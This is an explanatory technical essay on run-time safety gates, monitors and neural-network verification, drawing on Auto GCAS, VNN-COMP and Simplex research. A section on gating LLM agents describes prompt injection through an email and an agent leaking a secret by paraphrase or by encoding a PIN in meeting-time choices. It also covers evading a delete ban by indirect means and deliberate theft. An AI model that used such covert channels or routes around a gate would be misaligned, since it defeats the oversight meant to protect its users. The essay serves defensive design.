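When an assumption can't be checked directly, a statistical monitor can estimate how likely it is to hold. Designers then have to choose between fewer false alarms and faster detection. Suppose a camera scores how wet the road looks ten times a second, and the monitor checks each score. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would raise an average of 36 false alarms an hour on a dry road.

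To detect 95% of wet roads at that setting, the monitor has to average 23 scores, which takes 2.3 seconds. Reducing false alarms to one every 100 hours requires a much higher threshold and averaging 45 scores, which takes 4.5 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels 44 m further before the alarm.

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tested statistical monitors on two simulated systems whose neural-network controllers they had verified offline. The first was an underpowered car that had to build up enough speed to climb a hill within 110 steps. The proof assumed the gentler of two hills and certain combinations of starting position and sensor error. The second was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Its proof assumed certain positions and headings, and that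 the vehicle moved as modelled. The experiments violated both kinds of assumption, for example by giving one of the vehicle's fins a 33% chance of getting stuck.

In each system, one monitor estimated the probability that the position or starting conditions were within the verified region, and another estimated the probability that the motion fitted the model. Ruchkin and colleagues combined the two estimates, most simply by multiplying them. The offline proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so they could prove that if the combined estimate exceeds the assumptions' probability of holding by at most e, it also exceeds the probability of safety by at most e. Their error bound for the product needs further conditions, including a form of independence between the assumptions.

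The table shows how often each method gave a safe case a higher score than an unsafe one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Method | Car on the hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the verified region | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Monitor of the motion | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| Product of the two | 78.4% | 82.1% |
| Bayesian combination | 76.0% | 91.7% |

The Bayesian combination needs data in which both monitors ran together, whereas engineers can develop the monitors for the product separately.

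Combining the monitors helped, but their performance is still well short of the 5% miss rate in the earlier example. Ruchkin and colleagues don't report miss and false-alarm rates at a particular threshold, but their scores can be roughly converted to such rates if the monitor's outputs for safe and unsafe cases follow bell curves of equal width. For the underwater vehicle, detecting 95% of the unsafe cases would then require alarms in about 63% of the safe ones with the product, and about 38% with the Bayesian combination. These rates apply to single moments. Over a whole run, the monitor has many chances to raise an alarm, so it would miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms.

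The monitors could also be overconfident. In the worst range of scores, the product overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points on both systems. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. This removed the problem for the underwater vehicle but barely reduced it for the car, where one monitor became less conservative at confidence levels above 90%. The researchers suggest using such monitors to give early warnings, not to make the final decision about safety.

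Missing a violation of the assumptions was dangerous in both systems. When the assumptions failed, the car reached the top in time in only 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed within its limits in only 6%. The three-term bound, which counts every missed violation as harm, would therefore be only slightly pessimistic here. It would be far too pessimistic for a proof with very cautious assumptions, because many violations would be harmless.

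### Monitoring the operating domain

A system's *operating domain* is the set of conditions for which engineers have validated it, such as daylight, dry roads and speeds below 80 km/h. Checking these conditions is often easier than checking the physical assumptions directly. For example, a thermometer can warn of possible ice before the car has to brake on it.

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a deployed vehicle must keep checking whether its validated assumptions hold as visibility, sensor confidence and road conditions change, and must work out what a change means for safety. Zou points out that learned world models predict well but often don't represent operational assumptions or limits on uncertainty, so engineers have to specify these separately.

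An operating-domain monitor alone proves only that the listed conditions hold, if its sensors are correct. This supports the safety guarantee only if those conditions imply the assumptions in the proof. For example, a dry road above freezing may still be covered in oil. A monitor can also detect something unusual that has no bearing on safety. Ruchkin and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar-looking image of a stop sign, which may or may not invalidate a guarantee against collisions.

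Zou's essay reports no error rates, but the hill-climbing experiment shows how much an incomplete list can matter. One of its monitors, much like an operating-domain monitor, estimated whether the starting position and sensor errors were within the verified region. It ranked cases correctly 98.7% of the time on that task, but only 69.9% of the time when predicting safety, because the car could also fail if the hill was too steep, which the monitor didn't check.

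### Who monitors the monitor?

A monitor has its own assumptions. The tank's model monitor needs an accurate level sensor and clock, and statistical monitors need calibration data that resemble the conditions in which they will run. A second monitor could check these assumptions, but it would have assumptions too. Ruchkin and colleagues leave this problem open and list monitoring the assumptions of other monitors as a longer-term goal.

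Formal proof can rule out programming errors in the monitor itself. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) produce verified executable code for controllers and monitors and test it on commodity robot hardware. They describe the remaining safety question as whether the physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check at run time. No software proof can show that the sensor readings used in this check are accurate.

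The regress can be manageable without continuing forever, because the monitor's assumptions may be weaker and easier to test than the original ones. The tank's safety proof assumes that the valves, pipes and pump together deliver the right flow. The monitor needs only the level and the time, and staff can check the level with a second gauge. But a monitor's assumptions aren't guaranteed to be weaker. The underwater vehicle's monitors learned from runs in which the experimenters chose how often a fin would stick. It may be harder to test whether real faults resemble the ones in those runs than to test whether the fin works.

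The three-term bound shows that the regress matters most when A and the monitor's own assumptions tend to fail together. Suppose the monitor's assumptions fail in 2% of the cases where A fails, and the monitor then misses everything. The total rises only from 7.9 to 9.8 harmful runs per 10,000. If the same storm often causes both failures, so that the monitor's assumptions fail in half of the cases where A fails, the total rises to about 54. Adding another monitor helps little if the storm disables that one too.

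An offline proof of the policy depends just as much on its assumptions. With the same figures and no monitor, its bound is also 101 harmful runs per 10,000, and nothing warns the operators when its assumptions fail. Even an imperfect monitor can reduce the risk if its false alarms are rare or harmless, so the regress isn't a reason to prefer an unmonitored proof. Engineers can add the same monitor and fallback controller to a policy they have verified offline, and the same three-term bound then applies, so monitoring isn't a reason to prefer a gate either. The gated system starts with a practical advantage because it already has a fallback controller and a way to switch to it. But engineers proved that controller safe under A, so they still have to show that it works when A has failed.

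## Where has a gate replaced verification of the policy in practice?

One of the most widely used gates checks human pilots, not a learned policy. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service with the US Air Force in late 2014 and runs on more than 600 of its F-16 fighters. It guards against one kind of accident, in which an undamaged aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. In *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

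Nobody can verify a pilot offline, so the safety argument for Auto GCAS can't rely on a proof about whoever is flying. But the Air Force kept training pilots after it installed the system, so Auto GCAS added to the existing protections. This is the weakest of the three senses in which a gate can substitute for offline verification.

### How Auto GCAS decides

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position, altitude and known performance, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When its recovery manoeuvre would soon be too late to clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* classifies it as a Simplex design that defines its recoverable set implicitly, by simulating the recovery.

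In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He couldn't respond to the cockpit's pull-up warning or to his instructor, who called "recover" three times over the radio. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In Lockheed Martin's account of what appears to be the same incident, the student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder, so the recovery was not due to the fallback controller alone.

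Earlier systems only gave warnings. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why that wasn't enough. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, a conscious one may misunderstand it or fly the wrong manoeuvre, and frequent false alarms lead pilots to distrust the warnings.

### The rule against nuisance interventions

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three requirements. The first is to do no harm, so the system must never lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. The second is not to interfere with the mission, which may involve flying low, attacking ground targets or flying in close formation. The third is to prevent a collision. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisances above recovering the aircraft.

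This reverses the order in the safety proofs, which put safety before performance. The reversal makes sense for a fighter because if Auto GCAS kept interrupting pilots, they might switch it off and lose its protection.

To find out when an intervention becomes a nuisance, researchers asked pilots to fly towards terrain and begin a recovery when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had started sooner or later than they intended. The results gave the designers a *nuisance budget*, the time between when pilots stop regarding a recovery as premature and the last moment when the most vigorous recovery would still clear the ground.

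Earlier attempts measured nuisance by height above the ground. Suppose the nuisance budget is 1.5 seconds (an invented figure). An aircraft descending at 900 feet per second, about the average rate in the Arizona incident, covers 1,350 feet in that time, while one descending at 100 feet per second covers 150. A gate with a fixed margin of 1,350 feet would interrupt the slower descent 13.5 seconds before the last safe moment, far too early for the pilot. A fixed margin of 150 feet would leave only 0.17 seconds in the faster descent. Lyons and colleagues report that the time limit is the same for all aircraft, because the calculation of the last safe moment already accounts for differences in how well they can manoeuvre.

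The budget also has to cover errors in the map, the position and the prediction. If these errors can add up to 400 feet, they take up 0.44 seconds of the budget in the fast descent but 4 seconds in the slow one. In the slow descent, the gate can't both wait as long as pilots want and guarantee that the aircraft clears the ground. Waiting ranks higher in the requirements, so such a design deliberately allows some false accepts.

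### Saves and missing denominators

The technology worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, describes how Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that decision in 2003. The analysis had counted accidents but left out flying hours, so it gave no accident rates. When Mapes added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

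In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If real emergencies were like those tests, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.18% of recoveries fail. But the test pilots were conscious and could prepare for each recovery, and many recoveries shared a flight, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Published counts of saves differ slightly. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so one count may be older than the other. Popular Science describes two of the rescues, in which pilots passed out over Nevada about six months apart. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* also reports three F-22s saved, including one whose pilot became disoriented over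 Alaska in June 2020.

These counts have the same problem as the analysis that Mapes corrected. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes that Auto GCAS should have prevented but didn't, and the number of times it intervened needlessly or caused harm. The best available figure for its coverage is an estimate from past accidents. According to Lyons and colleagues, the designers intended the system to prevent up to 98% of these accidents. If it prevented 98% of the accidents that account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, it would prevent about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths. Most of the remaining deaths fall outside its safety specification.

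In 2016 the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save ten lives over the remaining service life of the F-16. Both counts already exceed ten. The system may work better than expected, or the difference may be chance. Pilots may also have needed rescuing more often than before, possibly because they took more risks with the system installed.

Lyons and colleagues raise the possibility that pilots could use the system's display to fly lower. Two arrows on the display move together as an intervention approaches, which helped test pilots anticipate interventions and trust the system. The arrows also show how close to the ground a pilot can fly before the system intervenes. They interviewed 15 test pilots and report no cases of pilots using the arrows to fly lower. A learned policy rewarded for flying low would probably find and use the same boundary.

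### What carries over to a learned policy

The safety argument for Auto GCAS also applies to a learned policy, because it doesn't depend on the pilot's reasoning. If a policy replaced the pilot, the same recovery would still clear the same mountain. The evidence from service is less applicable, because it was collected with trained pilots, who fly safely nearly all the time.

Suppose an unverified policy would fly an aircraft into the ground once every 10,000 hours on average, and a gate prevents 98% of those crashes. The aircraft would still crash once every 500,000 hours. Commercial aviation is much stricter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* explains that developers have to show that an aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. If the gate fails in 2% of emergencies, meeting that standard requires a policy that causes at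 most one emergency in 20 million hours, or nearly 2,300 years of continuous flight. If the gate fails in only 0.18%, the limit is one in 1.8 million hours.

Engineers can't meet such a requirement by testing one aircraft. They need a much more reliable gate or strong evidence about the policy. This calculation uses results from a fighter system that wasn't designed to meet the commercial standard. A gate designed primarily for safety might do much better.

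An aircraft flown by a learned policy would also need a more capable fallback controller than Auto GCAS, which relies on the pilot to take over again. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls a fallback that hands back control a *recovery controller*, and one that keeps control for the rest of the task a *reversionary controller*. A policy with a persistent fault may dive again as soon as it regains control, so the aircraft would need a reversionary controller that can land it.

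Replacing the pilot with a learned policy could make other parts of the design easier. Interruptions don't annoy a policy as they would a pilot, and engineers can deny it access to the off switch. They can therefore accept more unnecessary recoveries in order to prevent collisions, though passengers or nearby aircraft may still limit how many are acceptable. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a study of a NASA system adapted for general aviation, measures both protection and nuisance for this reason, and counts any inappropriate restriction on the pilot as a nuisance.

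*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes gates as a near-term path to certifying autonomous controllers. Slagel and colleagues note that NASA and the standards organisation ASTM have published guidance on applying run-time assurance. Such guidance can help engineers build a sound gate, but a certifying authority still has to decide how much evidence about the policy to require.

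### Gates for agents that use software

The same architecture can apply to an AI *agent*, here a language model that uses software tools such as email, file storage and payments. The model only produces text, so to use a tool, it writes a request with the tool's name and inputs, and an ordinary program carries it out. Developers can put a gate in that program to check each request as a proposed action and allow or block it.

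Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, and the agent proposes paying £480 to an account. A *rule check* examines the request itself, for example whether the amount is below a limit and the account belongs to an approved supplier. A *data-flow check* examines where the inputs came from. The gate blocks the payment if the account number came from the email, which a fraudster could have written, but allows it if the number came from the company's own supplier records. When the gate blocks a payment, the program returns an error, and the agent can try something else or ask the user.

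A spending limit shows how the safety proof works here. Suppose the agent may spend at most £500 a day. The gate has to keep a running total, because a £500 limit on each payment would still allow ten payments of £480, which add up to £4,800. The recoverable set contains every total up to £500, and the fallback action is to make no payment, which leaves the total unchanged. If the gate passes a payment only when the new total is at most £500, the total never exceeds the limit that day, whatever the agent proposes, even if hidden instructions in an email mislead it.

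The proof is simpler than the one for the braking car, but it also depends on assumptions. The payment tool must charge exactly the amount requested, so the gate has to include fees and currency conversion. The gate must also record each payment before checking the next. If the agent submits two payments of £480 at once, the gate will approve both if it compares each with an old total of zero. No other tool may be able to spend money either. An agent that can't make a bank transfer might still order goods through a shopping account with a saved card.

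### Keeping information secret

Secrecy is harder to enforce than a spending limit because information can change form. Suppose a company wants to stop an agent from sending the contents of a confidential file to outsiders. A gate can block an email that copies the file word for word, but the agent could paraphrase the file instead. To be safe, the gate has to treat everything the agent writes after reading the file as confidential, so it also blocks harmless emails, such as a reply about lunch.

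Even a tightly restricted message can carry a secret. Suppose an agent has read a four-digit PIN, and a gate lets it send outsiders only a meeting time chosen from ten slots. If the recipient knows which digit each slot stands for, the agent can reveal the PIN in four messages, each of which satisfies the rule. A gate that tracks what the agent has read would block all four, but it would also stop the agent from arranging meetings.

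The alternative is to keep the secret away from the agent. The agent refers to the document as "file 7", and a trusted program passes the contents directly to an approved tool. The agent can then have the file archived or sent to the company's lawyer without reading it. This supports a strong guarantee, provided no other tool returns information about the contents. But the agent can't summarise the file or answer questions about it, which may be what the user wanted help with.

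Even a low rate of unnecessary refusals can add up. If a task takes 20 tool calls and the gate wrongly refuses 1% of them, about 18% of tasks will have at least one refusal, assuming refusals are independent. Fewer than 18% may fail, because some agents will find another way to finish. Developers could instead have the gate ask the user to approve doubtful calls, but this recreates the nuisance problem of Auto GCAS. A user who gets too many requests may approve them without reading them or switch the gate off.

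### Which premises fail for a general-purpose agent?

The next table compares Auto GCAS with the spending limit and with a gate meant to prevent all serious harm by a general-purpose agent.

| Premise | Auto GCAS | Spending limit | All serious harm by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | Don't hit the ground | Spend at most £500 a day | No complete formal statement |
| Model of effects | Aircraft motion and a terrain map | Addition of payments and fees | Would have to cover people and other software |
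| Recoverable set | States from which the pull-up clears the terrain | Totals up to £500 | Unknown for most tasks |
| Fallback | Roll level and pull up | Make no payment | Refuse, which can leave a task half finished |
| Channels to check | Flight controls | Every tool that can spend | Every tool and every message that someone may act on |

The missing model of effects causes most of the other gaps. Without one, engineers can't tell which states are recoverable or whether refusing an action is safe. The effects of an email depend on who reads it and what they do next, which again raises the dispute over world models for open-ended settings. Similarly, if an agent proposes running a program, the gate would have to determine what the program will do, and no method can do this for every possible program.

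Developers can sometimes avoid having to predict what a program will do by restricting what it can reach. They can run it on a computer with no network connection and no access to important files. The gate then has to check only what leaves that computer. This works well for a calculation that returns a number, but not for a program that has to update a live website, because its purpose is to change something outside the computer.

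Zheng and colleagues face a related problem in vehicles and robots that use *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data. Safety rules for these machines refer to objects and distances, but the sensors supply images, so a neural network has to translate the images into those terms. They acknowledge that this translation is often incomplete in open-world settings. They want components to report "unknown" when the evidence is too weak, so the rest of the system can respond cautiously. Their design uses Simplex at run time, and foundation models help build the system's picture of the world but don't control the machine directly. The work is a research agenda and provides no evidence about how often such a gate would succeed.

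Refusing a request is often a good fallback for a general-purpose agent, since most files and accounts stay as they are when nobody acts. Refusal fails when the agent is partway through a task that can't safely stop, like the record transfer described earlier. Transactions help with such tasks only if designers identify them in advance.

The list of channels is also much longer than for an aircraft. An agent forbidden to delete files might overwrite them with empty ones, change their permissions or ask a colleague to delete them. Blocking named actions therefore gives weak protection. A gate that allows only listed actions is safer, because a tool that nobody considered is unavailable by default. However, the agent can't use new tools until someone has analysed them.

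Under these conditions, a gate can still guarantee several narrow properties, such as that an agent never writes outside one folder, never emails an address that isn't on a list, and never passes a value marked as secret to an outgoing tool. These are requirements on the agent's requests, so proving them takes a correct description of the tools but no prediction of how people will respond. These properties don't ensure that the agent edits the right file in its folder or tells the truth to the people on its list.

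Such properties are most valuable when they limit the damage directly. If payments are limited to £500 a day, a company that reviews its accounts weekly can lose at most £3,500 in payments before someone checks, whether the cause is a fraudulent email, a mistake or a deliberate attempt by the agent to steal.

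## What does verifying the policy offline still add?

A spending limit caps how much an agent can lose, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will pay the right supplier, or pay anyone at all. That depends on which actions the policy chooses from those the run-time check allows. Testing gives some evidence about those choices, but only in situations that resemble the tests. If engineers could produce an offline proof for the network, it would cover every situation in the world model.

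### What verification tools can attempt

Since 2020, researchers have compared tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, which ended in July 2026. Each question consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving that the condition always holds or for finding an input that violates it, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2026 competition had 3,618 questions about 553 networks, with an average time limit of about two and a half minutes. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

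The table lists some of the 2026 questions. A listed question was posed but not necessarily answered, since a tool may run out of time.

| Network | What the tools try to prove | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | The modelled quadrotor settles at its goal | 275 | 6 | About 30 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | The collision-avoidance advice is acceptable in a range of encounters | 13,000 | 5 | About 2 minutes |
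| Vision transformers | Tiny changes to an image don't change its class | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | The steering stays close to a simple formula | 203,000 | 4 | 15 minutes |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | Changes to chosen pixels don't change the class | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes |

The difficulty of a verification question depends on more than the network's size. Some of the VGGNet questions change a single pixel, and others change all 150,528. The vision transformers are tiny compared with VGGNet, but their designers still had to limit them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. The language models that operate software are transformers with billions of parameters, and for most of their tasks nobody has formally stated what a correct output would be.

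Even a successful proof may not quite match the program that runs, because many tools reason as if the network calculated with exact numbers, whereas computers round their results. If an output lies very close to the limit, rounding can push it over. The organisers now recheck every reported violation with one fixed version of standard software, but acknowledge that borderline results can still differ on other systems.

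Verification tools may improve quickly. Two researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build vibecheck in two months, and it came second in 2026. Anyone who relies on its proofs also has to trust its code.

### A proved output can still lead to a crash

Suppose engineers prove that the network controlling a car always brakes at 2 m/s² or more when an obstacle is within 40 m. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and starts braking at 2 m/s² when the obstacle is 40 m away, it still hits the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). The proof is correct, but it covers only the network's outputs, not the car's resulting motion.

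Most competition questions are of this kind, known as *open-loop* verification. A *closed-loop* proof covers the whole controlled system, in which each output changes the state and therefore the next input. So far, "offline verification" has meant a closed-loop proof. The neural controllers for the hill-climbing car and the underwater vehicle in the monitoring experiments had such proofs.

An open-loop tool can help with a closed-loop problem, as the quadrotor questions show. Researchers trained a small network to imitate the quadrotor's motion. They combined it with the controller and a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and falls as the system moves. If a tool proves that the function falls throughout the region where its value is below some level, the modelled quadrotor converges to its goal from anywhere in that region. To apply the result to a real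 quadrotor, engineers would also have to bound the difference between its motion and the network's imitation of it.

Verification requires a similar substitute for the camera. The taxiing controller steers by images of the taxiway, so its designers attached a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation, such as lighting. The combined network has only four inputs, but a proof about it covers only images that the generator can produce.

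Closed-loop proofs remain slow even for small networks. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* reports offline checks of four barrier certificates for one satellite approaching another, a system with six variables. The tool proved a certificate with 2 layers of 8 neurons in 50 seconds and one with 4 layers of 8 in 253 seconds. After two hours, it still had no answer for one with 8 layers of 16. It found an error in a certificate with 16 layers of 16 in 6 seconds. Finding an error can be faster than completing a proof because the tool needs to find only one bad state instead of ruling out all of them.

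### Reaching the goal and rarely needing rescue

Reaching the goal is a liveness requirement. A run-time gate that uses no information about the policy can guarantee it only if the fallback controller can itself reach the goal. A closed-loop proof can establish it for a particular policy. For the hill-climbing car, the proof showed that, under its assumptions, the policy would reach the top in time.

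A proof that a policy reaches its destination may stop applying once engineers add a gate that checks actions at run time. If the policy steers a car closer to a pillar than the gate allows, the gate may stop the car there, although the policy alone would have reached the destination. Engineers therefore have to prove that the car arrives with the policy and gate together, or that the gate never intervenes.

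A further benefit of the second option is that the gate intervenes only when one of the proof's assumptions fails. Suppose a gate is designed for wet roads, and engineers prove that on dry roads, with sensors working as modelled, the policy never proposes anything the gate would refuse. They still need the gate, because the proof doesn't cover wet roads.

This would help an aircraft meet the commercial aviation standard. If the gate fails in 2% of emergencies, the standard allows at most one emergency in 20 million flight hours. With an offline proof, engineers no longer have to fly that long to learn how often the policy causes an emergency. But they have to show that the proof's assumptions fail no more than once in 20 million hours, which may be just as hard.

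A partial proof can help too. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* mentions an earlier method in which offline analysis of the policy identifies the regions where a shield has to act, so the policy can run without interference elsewhere.

### Properties that compare runs

Some requirements concern several runs at once. For example, if a network estimates how many records match a database query, a broader query should never produce a smaller estimate. Checking an estimate of 400 records for a narrow query against this rule requires the network's estimate for a broader query.

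A requirement of this kind is a *hyperproperty*. Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if every run in T belongs to P, so a monitor can judge each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable *sets* of runs, and the system satisfies it if T as a whole belongs to H. A limit on the probability of harm also depends on the whole set of runs, so no gate can always allow exactly the policies that respect it.

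Secrecy is another example. The agent that could reveal a PIN through its choice of meeting times must choose the same times whatever the PIN is. If engineers could prove this about the policy, the gate could let the messages through instead of blocking them all, but nobody can yet prove it for a large language model.

The tools have begun to handle such questions for small networks. The competition's original specification language couldn't state a property that uses the same network more than once. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0, the version introduced in 2026, can. One new set of 50 questions is about monotonicity, the property in the database example, for ACAS Xu networks.

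A gate with access to the policy could also check some comparisons at run time. It could run a copy of the database network on the broader query before releasing the answer to the narrow one. This at least doubles the computation and covers only the queries the gate compares. The check is also much harder if the policy acts over many steps, because the gate would have to simulate a second environment alongside the real one.

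### Fewer futures to guard against

A gate designed without information about the policy must allow for everything the policy might do before the next check. If the gate uses only the car's state and runs once a second, it has to predict two seconds ahead. A car that starts at 20 m/s and accelerates at 3 m/s² covers 46 m in that time and reaches 26 m/s, from which it needs 56.3 m to stop, so the gate must take over when the obstacle is 102.3 m away. If engineers have proved that the policy never accelerates at more than 1 m/s², the car covers at most 42 m and needs at most another 40.3 m to stop, so the gate doesn't have to take over until the obstacle is 82.3 m away.

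This open-loop proof, the easier kind, saves 20 m. But a simple limiter on the accelerator would save the same distance without any proof about the network, and would still work after retraining. With the limiter in place, the proof would only show that the limiter will never interfere. Analysing the policy is more useful when its future actions depend on the situation in ways that no simple limiter can reproduce.

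The policy can also output its planned commands while the system runs. In Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, the gate receives a sequence of future commands from the policy and predicts every state they could lead to. It accepts the plan if it ends in the region where the fallback controller is known to work. As in black-box Simplex, the gate stores each accepted plan and completes it if a later one fails the check, but here the policy supplies every command in the plan instead of only the first. The fallback controller then takes over.

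The test used a model car one-tenth the size of a real one. The car must either pass a "clock tower" 2.54 m from the start at 2 m/s or faster, or stop before reaching it. The fallback controller can only brake, so before the tower its region contains only states from which the car can stop in time. The highest speed among those states is 1.66 m/s, at the starting line, so a gate that kept the car within them would never let it pass the tower.

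A person drove the car by remote control, with a 250-millisecond delay that let the gate treat the latest commands as a plan. The driver first sent commands that would take the car past the tower fast enough, so the gate let it leave the region. The driver then sent commands that might have slowed the car too much. The gate rejected them and executed the stored plan, and the car passed the tower fast enough. The gate did not depend on the driver's stated intentions, because it could carry out the plan itself.

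Abate and colleagues describe, but do not measure, a trade-off in this design between work done before deployment and computation at run time. If engineers prove the fallback controller safe in a larger region, the policy can more easily find an acceptable plan. With a smaller region, the gate must look further ahead and calculate the reachable states more precisely to avoid rejecting safe plans.

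### When the policy changes

Developers often keep improving a controller after deployment, and each retraining calls for a new offline proof. This can be quick when the tools succeed. The time limits for all 186 ACAS Xu questions in the competition add up to six hours. The greater risk is that the new network violates the specification, or satisfies it but the tool can't prove so in time. Either problem may delay a small, useful update indefinitely.

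A gate's safety proof still holds after the policy is updated, but its recoverable set may be a poor fit for the new policy. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025), Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues let the gate enlarge the set as the policy reaches new states. In their simplest example, a value must stay between −3 and 8, and engineers have proved that the fallback controller is safe when it starts anywhere from −1 to 2. The policy proposes an action that would take the value to 4. The gate calculates what the fallback controller would do from there, confirms that it would return the value to the proved range, and extends the range to 4.

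When the policy later tries to reach 6, the same calculation fails because from 6 the fallback controller would let the value rise past 8. The gate then searches for a *patch*, a short sequence of actions that leads back to the proved range. Moving down twice works, so the gate adds those moves to the fallback controller. Maderbacher and colleagues prove that neither kind of extension invalidates the gate's earlier proofs.

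Three policies ran in a simulation of two connected water tanks. Whenever the second tank fell below 0.12 m, it had to reach 0.3 m again within 30 time units. One policy never added any water, so the fallback controller had to step in shortly before each deadline. Another added water constantly, and the third added it at random. The gate kept all three within the specification, and its proved region grew differently for each.

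In a second simulation, a car drove laps of two Formula 1 circuits, Spielberg and Silverstone. The gate needed many new proofs on the first lap, but only about 40 per lap later on. It needed more proofs for a policy that followed an optimised racing line than for one that stayed in the middle of the road. Maderbacher and colleagues tested these policies separately, not as an update from one to the other, but the difference suggests that a more ambitious update would trigger a new round of proofs.

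The timings quantify the trade-off that Abate and colleagues describe. Computing the first recoverable set took about 20 minutes, each extension less than a second, and an ordinary check about 10 milliseconds. If the onboard computer can't finish an extension before the next action, the fallback controller has to act in the meantime. Searching for patches is much slower. Ten simulated laps with patching took 4 hours for the Spielberg track and 18 for Silverstone, so the researchers recommend searching for patches in a simulator before deployment.

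The gate can also try to prove a larger area at once. Across 15,000 decisions, making the area four times as large in each dimension reduced extensions from 2,945 to 803. But larger areas more often include a state from which recovery fails, and the fallback controller took over 268 times instead of 123. The car in this model can change speed instantly, so it has no braking distance. Both the proofs and the recoveries would be harder with a real car.

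### Proving and repairing during operation

Most of the computation in an offline proof goes to states that the system never visits. If a check needs 100 points along each variable, covering every combination of the satellite's six variables takes a trillion points, while covering a single path takes roughly a hundred. Nobody knows the path in advance, but the satellite can reach only a small part of the space in a few seconds.

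*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, from July 2025, uses this to check a neural certificate while the satellite flies. The monitor treats the policy as a black box and knows only the limits on its thrust. Every 0.1 seconds it does the following:

1. It calculates a region containing every state the satellite could reach within a set time.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor lets the satellite continue.
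3. Otherwise, it looks for the certificate's boundary between the current state and the unsafe one.
4. It checks the certificate's conditions there and in neighbouring areas within reach. If a condition fails, it triggers a fail-safe response.

Within each of these areas the network reduces to a linear formula, which makes the check fast. Checking took under 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead. The monitor found violations in the certificate that the offline tool had failed to settle in two hours. The largest certificate was also faulty, and the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

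Many of those warnings may have been unnecessary, because the satellite might never have entered the faulty area. Knowing the policy would reduce this problem, because the monitor could leave out thrusts the policy never chooses. The safety theorem also requires every check to finish within 100 milliseconds, which an average of 16 milliseconds doesn't guarantee. And if the satellite is already close to the boundary, the fail-safe response may come too late.

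Warnings can also help developers improve the policy. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, monitored a policy that flies a delivery drone among 1,024 others, together with its neural certificate. They had no model of the drone's motion and could only run the simulator. Their monitor recorded states where the drone was unsafe or the certificate failed to meet one of its conditions, and they retrained the policy and the certificate on those states.

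After 1,000 monitored runs and retraining, the share of time the drone spent in safe states rose from 93.99% to 99.13%. Retraining only on states that were already unsafe raised it to 96.61%, although that method collected more examples (878 against 548). The certificate probably helped because it can reveal a dangerous course before a collision, while a different action could still prevent it.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired policy still has no guarantee. The drone is in an unsafe state 0.87% of the time, or about one second in a 120-second run. The certificate still violated one of its conditions about 9% of the time, so it does not prove that the drone is safe.

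### Gate, proof or both

The last column of the table assumes that engineers prove the policy's progress with the gate in place.

| | Gate alone | Offline proof alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
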